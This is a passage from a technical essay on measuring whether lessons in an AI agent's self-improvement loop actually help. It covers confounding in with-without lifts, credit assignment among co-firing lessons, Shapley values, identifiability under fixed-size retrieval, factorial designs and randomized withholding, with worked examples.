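| All | 450 | 0.408 | 550 | 0.555 | −0.15 |

The lesson helps in both kinds of work, yet its lift is −0.15. Repairs make up 89% of the sessions with the lesson but only 18% of those without it. In general,

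lift = effect + (what the sessions with the lesson would have earned without it − what the other sessions earned)

Here that is 0.03 + (0.378 − 0.555) = −0.147. More data won't shrink the term in parentheses. After a month of 1,500 sessions, the estimated lift has a standard error of about 0.013, so the wrong estimate is about 11 standard errors below zero.

Differences between tasks are often much larger than the effect of any advice. In *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026), an agent without stored tips completed 89.5% of tasks at the easiest level and 54.0% at the hardest. Tips raised those figures to 91.2% and 58.7%. The gap between levels was 35.5 points and the largest gain from tips was 4.7, so a fairly small imbalance in difficulty between tasks with and without tips could hide the gain.

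*Skill Following* (Cho and Park, 2026) measured how often such comparisons go wrong. Language models solved programming problems with access to a small, searchable library of skills, which are longer written instructions. The usual lift compares a model's accuracy on tasks where it retrieved a skill with its accuracy on tasks where it did not. The paper checked this against the same-task gain, the change in accuracy on the retrieval tasks when the model had the library rather than working without it. On three sets of 80 short Python problems, the two measures had opposite signs for 5, 6 and 3 of the 13 models with enough data. On one set, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a lift of +31.6 points but a same-task gain of −9.1. On a second benchmark, Qwen3-235B had a lift of −7.0 points but a same-task gain of +15.5. With so few tasks, some of the smaller disagreements are probably noise, but the models' accuracy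 without skills confirmed that the two groups of tasks differed in difficulty.

### Bob's harmful lessons

Bob's with-without analyses ran into this problem early. *When Helpful Lessons Look Harmful*, from 15 March 2026, covers 577 sessions and 16 lessons with significantly negative lifts. A lesson about verifying external actions had a lift of −0.128, about six standard errors below zero. Most of the 16 fired in reactive sessions, where Bob answered notifications, reviewed code or repaired failed builds. Those sessions produce less new work and so earn lower rewards. Another lesson fired in 69% of sessions because its keywords matched a list of open code contributions that appeared in the prompt regardless of the task. Bob narrowed that lesson's keywords and dismissed the other negative lifts as false alarms.

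Later that day Bob reread one of them, a lesson about persisting with failing builds, and changed the verdict. *When Persistence Becomes a Vice* (Bob, 2026) reports that the lesson recommended five to ten or more attempts, cited as a success a case that took 11 attempts over four hours, and gave no advice on when to stop. Its lift was −0.054 overall and −0.022, −0.218 and +0.053 over three successive periods, of which only the −0.218 was significant. The new version tells the agent to weigh cost against value after three attempts or 30 minutes.

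The rewrite is sensible, but the lifts do not establish that the lesson did harm. Bob cleared several lessons with more negative lifts, and this one differed from them in its text. Its lift also turned positive before the rewrite. Bob attributes the recovery to an earlier narrowing of the keywords, which would mean that the lift depended heavily on which sessions the lesson fired in. An agent that spends four hours on a formatting fix loses time for other work, but it is unknown how often the lesson caused that.

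The loop acted on these numbers even though the problem was known. On 25 March, *130 Lessons, Then We Deleted Six* (Bob, 2026) announced the first automatic archiving, which removed six lessons. The rule was to remove any lesson with a negative lift, at least 10 sessions and p below 0.10. Bob gives plausible reasons for removing the six, such as advice that software had since made redundant, but the rule doesn't check for such reasons. The useful repair lesson in the table above would more likely than not meet these criteria after one day.

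In early April the analysis still flagged 23 lessons as harmful. *23 Harmful Lessons. Actually 2* (Bob, 2026) describes a new function that sorts such lessons by possible sources of confounding:

| Label | Lessons | Reason for discounting the lift |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost | 10 | The lesson's file no longer exists |
| Workflow selector | 4 | It fires at the start of complex sessions |
| High match rate | 3 | It fires in over 80% of sessions, so few remain for comparison |
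| Other | 4 | It fires mostly in monitoring or debugging |
| No label | 2 | |

Each label gives a possible explanation for a lift, but not how much of the lift it explains. A missing file means nobody needs to act on the lesson, but the lesson may have been deleted because it did harm. A small comparison group makes a lift noisy, but the significance test already allows for that.

Later in April, the run of 2,058 sessions that compared lessons within categories found 31 significantly helpful lessons and, according to Bob, no genuinely harmful ones. Bob labeled four lessons with lifts between −0.215 and −0.299 instead of counting them as harmful. He attributed the lowest lift, for a lesson about monitoring, to the fact that monitoring sessions score lower. But comparing only monitoring sessions with each other should already have removed that difference. Either substantial confounding remained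 after the adjustment or the lesson does some harm, and we can't tell which from the label.

### The helpful lessons are confounded too

Confounding can make a lesson look better than it is as easily as it can make it look worse. Bob's best example is a lesson called progress-despite-blockers, which suggests ways to find useful work when the main tasks are stuck.

| Date | Sessions | Comparison | Lift |
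|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March | 577 | All sessions | +0.305 |
| 15 March | 620 | Described as within category | +0.30 |
| 31 March | 1,353 | All sessions | +0.111 |
| 31 March | 1,353 | Within category | −0.021 |

The second row comes from *Which Agent Lessons Actually Work?* (Bob, 2026) and the last two from *Teaching an AI to Improve Its Own Instructions* (Bob, 2026). Controlling for category accounts for only part of the fall from +0.305 to −0.021, since the raw lift had already dropped to +0.111 in the larger log. The average reward had also risen from 0.14 to about 0.37, so the grading had probably changed too. An earlier analysis that supposedly controlled for category gave +0.30, which is hard to reconcile with the later result, and Bob doesn't explain the difference. By the end of March, Bob thought that the lesson tended to fire in sessions that were already going well, and that the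 data couldn't show whether it helped.

Bob rarely applied that caution to other positive results. *Leave-One-Out Analysis* (Bob, 2026) attributes nearly all of 17 negative results to session type, but treats a lift of +0.27 for progress-despite-blockers as a finding about the value of mindset, with a caveat further down. *Why Your Recovery Lessons Look Harmful* (Bob, 2026) treats any lesson that fires in more than 30% of sessions as probably confounded, but lists two lessons that fired in 40% and 43% of sessions as genuinely helpful.

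The lesson at 40% concerns the format of commit messages. *Which Lessons Actually Help AI Agents?* (Bob, 2026) reports that its lift reached +0.300 in one period and suggests that writing clear messages encourages clear thinking. A more mundane explanation is that the lesson fires when the agent is committing work, and sessions that commit work earn higher rewards.

Other verdicts changed with the sign of the lift. The browser-verification lesson was among the top helpers in March, with a lift of +0.249. When its lift was −0.08 in April, Bob suspected leftover confounding because browser sessions are hard, though they were presumably hard in March too. A lesson about starting new branches from the main one had negative lifts in three March posts. Bob attributed this to broad keywords in one post and hard sessions in another, while *What 693 Sessions Taught Us About Which Lessons Actually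 Help* called the data "decisive" and removed the lesson from a bundle. Its replacement, a lesson about staging files, had a lift of +0.182 in that post and −0.153 in the post about recovery lessons.

Bad results are explained away more readily than good ones in the record, and this affects Bob's summary of the whole library. The average lift across all lessons was +0.002. *Fixing the Lesson Saved the Lesson, But Broke the Dashboard* (Bob, 2026) reports that it rose to +0.060 after Bob excluded 32 lessons labelled as confounded, all with negative lifts. Excluding only lessons with negative lifts would make even a useless library look good. If 100 lessons have no effect, but 50 show a lift of +0.10 and 50 show a lift of −0.10 purely because of where they fire, dropping 30 of the negative ones raises the average from 0 to about +0.04.

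Treating positive and negative lifts differently is partly justified. Many of Bob's lessons respond to trouble, which biases their lifts downwards, and short, sensible advice is perhaps more likely to be useless than harmful. But it would be surprising if none of the 144 scored lessons were harmful. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) notes that on SkillsBench, a benchmark of agent tasks, carefully written skills raised the average pass rate but lowered it on 16 of 84 tasks. Chance probably accounts for some of those drops, but the result still gives little reason to expect no harmful lessons. A fairer procedure would assign the confounding labels from each lesson's keywords before anybody sees its lift, and apply them to both positive and negative lifts.

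### Stratification and regression

The usual remedy is stratification, which divides the log by task type, compares sessions with and without the lesson within each type, and averages the differences. In the first table this gives +0.03, the true effect. The method requires unconfoundedness, which means that within each type, whether the lesson fires must be unrelated to how well the session would have gone without it. *Causal Inference* (Wager, 2024) covers the method under that heading.

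Stratification helped Bob compare sessions run by gptme with those run by Claude Code, another program for running agents. *Confounded Experiments in Agent Evaluation* (Bob, 2026) gives average grades of 0.553 for gptme and 0.615 for Claude Code, and the bandit had been sending most work to Claude Code. But Claude Code ran 1,249 of its 1,987 sessions on the Opus models, while gptme ran 786 of its 1,027 on cheap ones. On the Sonnet models, the only tier in the data that both programs used, gptme scored 0.588 and Claude Code 0.555. The data include no gptme sessions on Opus, so they don't show which program would do better with those models. The programs may also have received different tasks.

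Regression makes the same kind of adjustment with an equation:

reward = a + b × fired + c × repair + error

Here "fired" is 1 if the lesson fired and 0 otherwise, and "repair" is 1 for repairs and 0 for building work. The values of a, b and c are those that minimize the sum of squared errors. The first table would give a = 0.60, b = 0.03 and c = −0.25, where b is the lesson's effect after adjusting for task type. Regression can adjust for several things at once, such as the task type, the model and the date, where stratification would leave only a handful of sessions in each group. However, it assumes that their contributions add up as the equation states.

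Both methods also have to combine results from task types in which the lesson's effect differs. *Not All Skills Help* (2026) warns that a skill can help on some tasks and hurt on others while its average effect stays near zero. If the invented lesson added 0.05 in repairs and subtracted 0.05 in building work, its average effect over the sessions where it fires would be +0.039. The regression above would give +0.014, because it puts more weight on task types with a more even split between sessions with and without the lesson. Weighting the two types equally would give 0. The +0.039 figure is the right one for deciding whether to keep the lesson unchanged, but the separate effects suggest it would be better to stop the lesson firing in building sessions.

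### What remains within a category

A category such as "repairs" still contains easy and hard tasks. For example, half the repairs might average 0.45 without the lesson and the other half 0.25, and the lesson might fire in 65% of the easier half and 95% of the harder half. The lesson still fires in 80% of repairs overall, and repairs still average 0.35 without it. Its lift among repairs is now −0.06, although its effect is still +0.03.

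Wrong labels do similar damage. If the agent's software mistook 20% of repairs for building work and 20% of building work for repairs, the stratified estimate for the lesson in the first table would be −0.10, and the adjustment would have removed only a quarter of the bias. Bob's labels have at times been worse. *When Your Task Selector Fixes Itself* describes a classifier that labelled 45% of sessions as triage when Bob expected 15%. *30% of My Sessions Were Lying to Me* (Bob, 2026) found that 533 of 1,763 records wrongly described productive sessions as having produced nothing.

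*Do Your Agent's Lessons Actually Help?*, a post about 513 of Bob's sessions, reports that controlling for category shrank the negative lifts by 30% to 60%, while most positive lifts remained. This is good evidence that task type was distorting the negative lifts, but much weaker evidence about the part that remained, which could be real harm, differences in difficulty within a category, or bad labels.

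Narrower categories would help up to a point. But keyword matching is close to deterministic, so two sessions with the same text will usually both receive the lesson or both go without it. An analyst who controlled for everything in the conversation would have almost no sessions left to compare. One condition for estimating a skill's effect from logs, according to Zhang (2026) in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, is that the log must contain some runs that loaded the skill and some that didn't in every situation of interest. The analyst also can't confirm from the log that an adjustment has accounted for all the confounding. *Offline recommender system evaluation under unobserved confounding*, which studies the same problem in recommendation software, stresses that unconfoundedness is untestable and shows that existing diagnostics fail to detect when it is violated.

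### Controlling for something the lesson changes

Adding controls can also make an estimate worse. An analysis should adjust for what was true before the lesson fired, such as the agent's task. Adjusting for something the lesson influences removes part of the lesson's effect from the estimate.

Bob's session categories carry this risk. According to *Building Observability for Autonomous Agent Sessions* (Bob, 2026), a classifier assigns them after the session from the agent's journal, giving most weight to the title, outcome and deliverables. Sessions that produced nothing go in the "noop" category, so a lesson that helps a stuck session produce something also changes its category.

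Suppose an agent's main task is blocked in 200 equally difficult sessions. A lesson about finding other work fires in 100 of them, chosen at random. It turns 30 sessions that would have been empty into modest coding sessions, each with a reward of 0.40.

| Category after the session | Without the lesson | With the lesson | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noop | 60 sessions, mean 0.10 | 30 sessions, mean 0.10 | 0 |
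| Code | 40 sessions, mean 0.50 | 70 sessions, mean 0.46 | −0.04 |
| All | 100 sessions, mean 0.26 | 100 sessions, mean 0.35 | +0.09 |

The lesson raises the average by 0.09, but the category-controlled lift, weighted by where the lesson fired, is −0.03. The rescued sessions lower the coding average, and the comparison within categories doesn't count the rescue itself because it moves sessions from one category to another.

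These figures resemble the results for progress-despite-blockers, whose lift went from +0.111 to −0.021. If that analysis used categories from the journal, a useful lesson could have produced the same pattern as a useless one that happened to fire in good sessions. Bob could avoid this problem by using the category the task selector chooses at the start of a session. A lesson inserted later cannot change that category, though the category will be wrong if the agent ends up doing something else.

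### Lessons that error messages trigger

Recovery lessons are the hardest to adjust for. In Bob's analysis of 308 sessions, a lesson about merge conflicts had a lift of −0.203. Its keywords included the message that an automatic merge had failed, so the session already had a problem when the lesson fired. Adjusting for task category does not account for this, because two coding sessions may look identical until one hits a conflict.

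Bob suggested controlling for whether a session involved a conflict. That would give a fair comparison if some conflict sessions had run without the lesson, but its keywords are meant to make it fire in all of them. The analyst could instead control for the total number of errors, but a good recovery lesson prevents later errors, so that total is partly a result of the lesson.

Comparing runs of the same task with and without a lesson can still mislead if the analyst keeps only the pairs in which the lesson fired. Zhang proves this with an artificial example that is easy to adapt to error messages. In the adapted version, every task succeeds half the time, the lesson has no effect, and the error that triggers it appears only in runs that are going to fail. The runs in which the lesson fires therefore all fail, while independent runs of the same tasks without it succeed 50% of the time. The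 lesson appears to lower the success rate by 50 percentage points because the analyst selected lesson runs that were already going to fail.

A fair comparison has to start at the moment of the error. The agent's software could save the session's full state there and continue it twice, once with the lesson and once without, so that both continuations start from the same conflict. Zhang points out that this requires restoring the environment exactly, which is impossible in many real tasks. The other option is to withhold the lesson at random when its keywords match, so that some sessions with the same error go without it.

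Bob proposed two stopgaps. The first is to add keywords that match earlier, such as "rebasing branch", so that the lesson can fire before the conflict. The second is to set a minimum probability of showing each recovery lesson, so that a biased score can't lead the bandit to suppress it. This minimum would also protect bad recovery lessons, so someone still has to read them.

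## Dividing credit among lessons that fire together

Even if every task were equally hard, an agent could still misjudge its lessons from a log, because several lessons usually share one prompt and one reward. A useless lesson can get a good score because it fired alongside a useful one.

Suppose a useful lesson fires in half of the invented agent's sessions and raises their average reward from 0.40 to 0.60. Another lesson has no effect but has similar keywords, so it fires in 90% of the sessions with the useful lesson and in 10% of the others. In 1,000 sessions, the log would look like this:

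| Lessons that fired | Sessions | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 450 | 0.60 |
| Useful lesson only | 50 | 0.60 |
| Useless lesson only | 50 | 0.40 |
| Neither | 450 | 0.40 |

The 500 sessions with the useless lesson average 0.58 and the 500 without it average 0.42, so its lift is +0.16, close to the useful lesson's +0.20. The two lessons' posterior means are even closer, at 0.58 and 0.60.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoMeRL*, call a version of this problem the memory-reward trap. They consider an agent that scores each stored memory by the average reward of the sessions that used it. As an estimate of what the agent would earn by always using that memory, the score has

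expected squared error = a² + σ²/n

where n is the number of firings, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and a is credit that belongs to other causes, such as neighbouring memories. For the useless lesson, a is 0.58 − 0.50 = 0.08, since inserting it everywhere would leave the average reward at 0.50. With σ at 0.25, the two terms are about equal after 10 firings, and after 100 firings a² makes up 91% of the total.

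More exploration doesn't solve this. When the researchers made their agent try rarely used memories more often, those memories received more feedback, but the agent's performance fell. They attribute the drop to weakly relevant memories receiving credit for successful sessions in which they appeared. *Spatial Memory Agent* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in its own system and interprets its scores as averages under the current retrieval policy, rather than as each memory's causal value.

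### What regression can separate

A regression that includes both lessons can divide the credit correctly:

reward = a + b₁ × useful + b₂ × useless + error

The table above gives a = 0.40, b₁ = 0.20 and b₂ = 0. The regression estimates b₂ by comparing sessions that have the same status for the useful lesson: the 450 with both lessons against the 50 with only the useful one, and the 50 with only the useless one against the 450 with neither. The groups of 50 make this estimate noisier than the lift. Its variance is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the two lessons' firing. Here r is 0.8 and the factor is 2.8, so 1,000 sessions give about as precise an estimate as 360 in which the lessons fired independently.

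The penalty is larger for rare lessons. If two lessons each fire in 5% of the invented agent's sessions, and each fires in 90% of the sessions where the other does, the factor is about 5. Estimating either effect with a standard error of 0.025 would then take 211 days instead of 42.

If the lessons always fire together, the two middle rows of the table are empty and no amount of data can separate their effects. The regression can estimate only the sum, which is 0.20. Effects of 0.20 and 0, 0.10 and 0.10, or 1.00 and −0.80 fit the log equally well.

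### When removing one lesson changes nothing

Ablation correctly identifies the useless lesson, because rerunning the tasks without it leaves the average reward unchanged. But it underestimates the effects of useful lessons when they are redundant. Suppose either of two lessons raises the average reward from 0.40 to 0.60, and using both raises it no further. Removing just one leaves the reward at 0.60, so ablation gives each lesson an effect of 0. If the agent archived both on this evidence, its average reward would fall back to 0.40.

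The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation, avoids this. If lessons are added to an empty prompt one at a time, a lesson's Shapley value is the average change in reward when it is added, taken over all possible orders. With the redundant pair, whichever lesson comes first adds 0.20 and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.10. The values always add up to the total gain from the full set.

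Ablation makes the opposite mistake when two lessons work only as a pair. The table compares the two situations.

| | Either lesson suffices | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward with neither | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Reward with one | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Reward with both | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Effect of each by ablation | 0 | +0.20 |
| Shapley value of each | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Interaction | −0.20 | +0.20 |

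The interaction is the gain from both lessons together minus the sum of their separate gains. It matters because the Shapley values are the same in both columns even though the right decisions differ. An agent can drop one of the redundant lessons without losing any of the gain, but it loses the entire gain if it drops one of the lessons that only work together.

*ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of office tasks such as handling email and scheduling, reports something close to the redundant case. The researchers gave agents skill files that documented the software, a general prompt with ten rules, both, or neither. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the agent program OpenClaw, either addition alone raised the success rate by 58 percentage points. The interaction was −60 points, so both together raised it by only 56. Removing one addition from the full setup would therefore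 have made that addition look useless, or even slightly harmful.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MeClear*, compared ablation with Shapley values by planting wrong memories in an agent's context. In one case, the agent had to say in which month a man was in Italy, and two paraphrased memories gave the wrong month. Either one alone halved the agent's accuracy, and adding the other did no further damage. In 285 cases with two redundant wrong memories, removing what ablation identified restored the right answer 6.3% of the time, compared with 68.4% for Shapley values estimated from 16 random orders. With a single wrong memory, the rates were 87.2% and 89.6%, so the advantage of Shapley values came mostly from cases in which memories interacted. The researchers built those cases on purpose, so the results don't show how often redundancy occurs in a real library.

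The same paper proves that each of r interchangeable memories has a Shapley value of 1/r of their joint effect. This creates a risk for a library similar to the one with ablation. If the invented agent held ten copies of a lesson worth 0.20, each would score 0.02, and a rule that archived everything below 0.05 would archive all ten. Archiving one lesson at a time and recomputing the values after each removal prevents this.

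Computing exact Shapley values requires the average reward for every subset of the lessons. A session with 8 lessons therefore needs 2⁸ = 256 prompts, compared with 9 for ablation, and a library of 150 lessons would need about 10⁴⁵. Each prompt also needs several runs, since rewards vary. Sampling 16 orders of the lessons reduces the 256 prompts to at most 114. Yang and colleagues prove a guarantee for sampling, but it is very conservative. It calls for about 4,600 orders to keep all eight errors below 0.05 with 95% probability, which is far more work than trying all 256 subsets.

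### Logs in which every prompt holds the same number of lessons

Few agents can do so many reruns, so most have to estimate the values from their logs. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (Behnam, November 2026) examines when a log contains enough information to do so. The paper is about stored memories in general, but its argument applies equally to lessons. In top-k retrieval, the agent always inserts the k items that look most relevant.

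Behnam writes the log as a matrix with one row per session and one column per lesson. An entry is 1 if the lesson fired in that session and 0 if it did not. In the simplest model, the lessons' effects add up:

expected reward = baseline + sum of the values of the lessons that fired

The baseline is what the agent would earn with no lessons. The log determines a lesson's value if every solution that fits the expected rewards gives that lesson the same value. This depends only on the matrix, so Behnam can check it before looking at any reward. The check requires only the number of sessions, how often each lesson fired, and how often each pair fired together.

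The paper's example has four lessons, A to D, and six sessions, one for each possible pair. These six sessions can't determine the five unknown numbers, because the three rows below, with numbers chosen for illustration, predict exactly the same reward in every session.

| | Baseline | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful lesson | 0.40 | +0.10 | +0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| All lessons helpful | 0.20 | +0.20 | +0.15 | +0.10 | +0.05 |
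| No lesson helpful | 0.60 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.15 |

For example, all three rows predict 0.55 for the session with A and B. Adding some amount s to every lesson's value and subtracting 2s from the baseline turns one row into another. Each session contains two lessons, so the changes cancel in every prediction.

In general, if every session contains exactly k lessons, adding s to every lesson's value and subtracting ks from the baseline leaves all the predictions unchanged. More sessions don't help, because each of them also contains k lessons. The argument still holds if the model includes interactions between lessons. Behnam proves a stronger result for pass-or-fail rewards. Under the mild condition that no outcome is certain, two different sets of values give every possible log the same probability, so no method of analysis is guaranteed to approach the true values as the log grows.

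Ordinary software gives no warning of this. A least-squares routine that returns the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients would report a baseline of 0.225 and values of 0.19, 0.14, 0.09 and 0.04 for the example, so all four lessons would look helpful whichever row was true.

### Varying the number of lessons

A log can determine the values if the number of lessons varies between sessions. In the example, a session with only lesson A would have an expected reward of 0.50, 0.40 or 0.60, depending on the row. One such session is enough in principle but hardly in practice, because a standard deviation of 0.25 in its reward would give every lesson's value a standard error of at least 0.25.

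Sometimes the agent has to vary which lessons it inserts as well as how many. Suppose it inserts the top three, five or eight lessons from a fixed ranking for each kind of task, so the top three are always present. If none of them appears further down another task's list, adding s/3 to the value of each top-three lesson and subtracting s from the baseline again leaves every prediction unchanged.

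Behnam's method, LEDGER, does both. It draws the number of memories at random from 3, 5 and 8, then fills about 40% of the places with the least-used of the 20 most relevant memories and the rest with the most relevant ones. When the log determines a memory's value, LEDGER reports it with a confidence interval, and otherwise it labels the value undetermined. It also merges memories that always appear together into one unit, whose value is the sum of theirs. Behnam proves that merging loses none of the values the log already determined. Because the procedure uses only the log, it will merge two unrelated memories with the same history and keep near-duplicates apart if they appeared in different sessions.

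Behnam checked 14 standard memory benchmarks in 55 configurations and found that none of the logs determined the value of any single memory. The check used no rewards, and the theorem already implies this result wherever the retrieval size is fixed. The check therefore shows how common it is to fix the retrieval size, but it does not measure how well any memory system performs.

The main test of LEDGER used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Behnam pooled the paragraphs of 300 questions into one store of 2,971 memories and ran the questions 24 times. All the methods in the table varied the number of memories.

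| Retrieval method | Share of values determined | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant only | 0.001 | |
| LEDGER | 0.797 | −2.6 points |
| Random set 10% of the time | 0.001 | −3.0 points |
| Random set 30% of the time | 0.989 | −13.3 points |

The 95% interval for LEDGER's loss of accuracy is 0.9 to 4.2 points. The loss came from questions for which ordinary retrieval had already found all the evidence, because LEDGER sometimes replaced a necessary memory with a rarely used one. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, ordinary retrieval found only 24% of the evidence, and LEDGER raised accuracy by 2.7 points. But LEDGER determined the values of only 32% of the memories there, compared with 19% for ordinary retrieval. In a smaller HotpotQA test, merging memories raised the share whose values were determined from 81.5% of memories to 99.2% of the merged units.

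### How far the result reaches

The theorem limits rankings less than its title might suggest. In all three rows of the four-lesson example, A is worth 0.05 more than B, B 0.05 more than C, and C 0.05 more than D. If effects add up, a fixed-size log is still enough to determine these differences, provided the lessons fire in enough different combinations. An agent that always fills eight places needs only these differences to choose the best eight lessons. Behnam notes that researchers who study systems that recommend lists of items similarly ignore the undetermined part, because it doesn't affect the value of a selection policy.

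The agent cannot tell from the log whether a lesson is better than no lesson. This matters when deciding whether to archive lesson D without a replacement, or whether the prompt should contain fewer lessons. Zhang similarly distinguishes the total effect of adding a component from its efficiency under a common budget.

The limit applies to the with-without comparison too. Sessions without lesson D have another lesson in its place, so D's lift compares it with its replacements. In the example, the lifts for A to D are +0.10, +0.03, −0.03 and −0.10, whichever row is true. When all lessons fire equally often in prompts of a fixed size, the lifts must average zero even if every lesson helps. This holds only loosely in Bob's log, where prompts vary in size and lessons vary in how often they fire, but it is still a reason not to treat the log's average lift of +0.002 as evidence that the library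 does nothing.

Interactions between lessons weaken the ranking too. If pairs of lessons can help or hinder each other, differences between Shapley values are also undetermined unless the library is exactly twice the size of the prompt. This follows from the invisible changes that Behnam derives, but it depends heavily on how the Shapley value is defined. In a library of 150 lessons, the value averages over prompts with anywhere from 0 to 149 other lessons, and the agent would never use most of those prompts. The agent can still compare lessons A and B by how the reward changes when B replaces A in otherwise identical eight-lesson prompts, because such prompts can occur in its log.

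In the paper's simulations, the average reward of the sessions that used each memory, which is roughly what a Beta posterior measures, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the true values. LEDGER reached 0.89, but only on the 31 of 40 memories whose values it reported. When each method chose which 30% of the memories to keep, LEDGER's store did slightly worse than the one from simple averages, partly because the procedure ranked undetermined memories last. Behnam did not complete the planned test of this on real data.

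Agents that match lessons by keyword often don't meet the theorem's main condition, since the number of matches varies from session to session. But a long, difficult session probably matches more keywords than a short, easy one. A regression could then attribute the effect of difficulty to having more lessons, which is the confounding problem again. Behnam gives the same caveat about retrieval by relevance, and describes the resulting values as associations unless retrieval is unrelated to how the task would have gone.

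LEDGER's confidence intervals also assume that past rewards do not influence which memories the agent retrieves. LEDGER's own rule satisfies this assumption because it depends only on how often each memory has appeared. A bandit violates it by using past rewards to choose memories. Suppose sessions with a certain lesson succeed half the time. The agent drops the lesson if its first session fails, and shows it once more if the first succeeds. The lesson's recorded success rate is then 0 half the time, 0.5 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time, which averages 0.375 instead of 0.5. The average is too low because a lesson that fails at first gets no more sessions to raise its rate, while one that succeeds at first gets a second session that can lower it.

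Statisticians have developed intervals that remain valid under such selection. In Behnam's simulations, the median width of these intervals was 6.6 times that of a simple interval when effects were additive, and 36 times when there were pairwise interactions. LEDGER's intervals were about 1.5 times as wide as the simple one. The bandit's influence does not change which values can be determined from a log, because that depends only on which lessons fired.

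### Bandits that choose whole sets

A bandit algorithm can treat the whole set of inserted lessons as one arm, so that the reward belongs to what the algorithm chose, as the theory requires. However, a library of 150 lessons contains about 5 trillion sets of eight, so the algorithm can't learn about each set separately. It has to assume some structure, usually that the reward is a baseline plus the sum of the lessons' values.

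To use Thompson sampling with this model, the algorithm keeps one joint posterior over all the values instead of 150 separate Beta posteriors. It draws a full set of values from that posterior and inserts the lessons with the highest draws. Suppose two lessons have always fired together, and the data have shown that their values add up to 0.20. If the prior standard deviation was 0.10 for each lesson, the posterior for each now has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.07, which will not shrink however often they fire together. Because the two values must add up to 0.20, a high draw for one lesson means a low draw for the other. If only one fits in the prompt, the algorithm will sometimes show one and sometimes the other, which provides the data needed to tell their values apart. Separate Beta posteriors would both narrow around 0.60, leaving little uncertainty to drive exploration.

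How quickly a bandit learns when it chooses several items at once depends on the feedback it observes. A news site that displays eight headlines can record clicks on each one, which is called semi-bandit feedback. An agent's session produces a single reward for the whole prompt, which is called full-bandit feedback, and Behnam says this is what an agent with a memory receives. *Agentic Context Engineering* has the model mark which bullets helped, in an attempt to get semi-bandit feedback.

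### Factorial designs

Statisticians separate the effects of several causes with a full factorial experiment, which tests every combination of factors, each on or off. A factor's main effect is the average result with it on minus the average with it off, over all settings of the others. In the table of 1,000 sessions, the useless lesson got credit for the useful one's effect because it was usually on when the useful one was. A factorial design avoids this by testing each lesson equally often with and without the other.

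*Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) used this design for an agent that translates mathematics into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Turning each of three tools on or off gave eight combinations. Feedback from Lean's compiler raised accuracy by 32.3 percentage points, and a search tool raised it by 6.8. The estimated gain from a translation tool was 0.9 points, with an interval that included zero.

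Factorial designs also use runs more efficiently than ablation. An ablation of eight lessons divides its runs among nine prompts and estimates each lesson's effect by comparing only two of them. In a factorial experiment, every run contributes to the estimate for every lesson. For the same total number of runs, the variance of each estimated effect is 4.5 times smaller than in the ablation.

The number of combinations doubles with each factor, but a carefully chosen fraction can suffice. With four factors, for example, a researcher can test all eight combinations of three of them and switch the fourth on only when exactly one or all three of the others are on. This takes 8 runs instead of 16, but the design cannot separate certain effects from each other, a problem called aliasing. Here it cannot distinguish each main effect from the three-way interaction of the other factors. *MemTrial*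 (2026) uses a design of this size to measure how memory contributes to an agent that manages investment portfolios. If the three-way interaction is negligible, the result equals the Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value that gives every subset equal weight.

Interactions are much harder to estimate. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent components on HotpotQA. A model with only main effects explained 87% of the variation in held-out results. Adding the ten pairwise interactions improved the fit to the training data but lowered the held-out figure to 75%, because 32 results were too few for so many terms. The invented library has 11,175 pairs of lessons. If its lessons fired independently, a given pair would fire together in fewer than four sessions a month. An agent at that scale can investigate a few suspicious pairs, but it has to assume that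 most of the others don't interact.

Ordinary factorial designs also don't fit a prompt with a fixed number of places, because they include combinations with every factor on and others with every factor off. In *TCARD*, Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026) developed designs for this constraint. In their example, each prompt contains exactly 3 of 15 possible instructions, and the budget covers 21 of the 455 combinations. A design as balanced as the arithmetic allows includes each instruction in four or five prompts and each pair in at most one. The researchers point out that fixing the number of instructions leaves the equations without a unique solution, the problem that Behnam found in agents' logs.

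All these designs require control over which lessons appear, which keyword matching doesn't provide. An agent can create some of the necessary variation during ordinary work by randomly leaving out each matching lesson with a known probability. Lessons that would otherwise fire together then sometimes appear separately, and the number of lessons in the prompt varies.

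## Withholding lessons at random to measure their effect

Withholding matching lessons at random also removes confounding. A session is eligible for a lesson if the lesson's keywords match at any point. When they match, the agent's software flips a coin and inserts the lesson only on heads. The analyst compares rewards after heads with rewards after tails and ignores ineligible sessions.

The lesson from the earlier confounding example matched in 400 repairs and 50 building sessions. It added 0.03 to both kinds but had a lift of −0.15. If the agent had flipped a fair coin in those 450 sessions, the log would on average look like this:

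| | Repairs | Building | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson inserted | 200 | 25 | 0.408 |
| Lesson withheld | 200 | 25 | 0.378 |

The difference is 0.03, which is the true effect. The coin flip doesn't depend on the task, so both groups have the same mix of tasks on average, including differences in difficulty that nobody recorded. The method also works for recovery lessons, because the software flips the coin for them only after the error has appeared.

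Romitelli built a system of this kind for the documents an agent receives as context. He explains in *Experimentation Is the Missing Evaluation Layer for Agent Memory* (2026) that skilled users know which documents to request and would often succeed without them, so the documents get credit for the users' skill. His software therefore assigns documents by coin flip as it assembles the prompt.

A few details can spoil the comparison. The software should randomize once per session, because a lesson's keywords may match several times, and it should record matches even when it withholds the lesson. The analyst should keep every eligible session in its assigned group, even if the agent ignored the lesson. Bob's lessons are files that the agent can open, so it may read a withheld lesson anyway, which pulls the measured effect towards zero. An agent that writes lessons after failures might also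 write the withheld lesson again.

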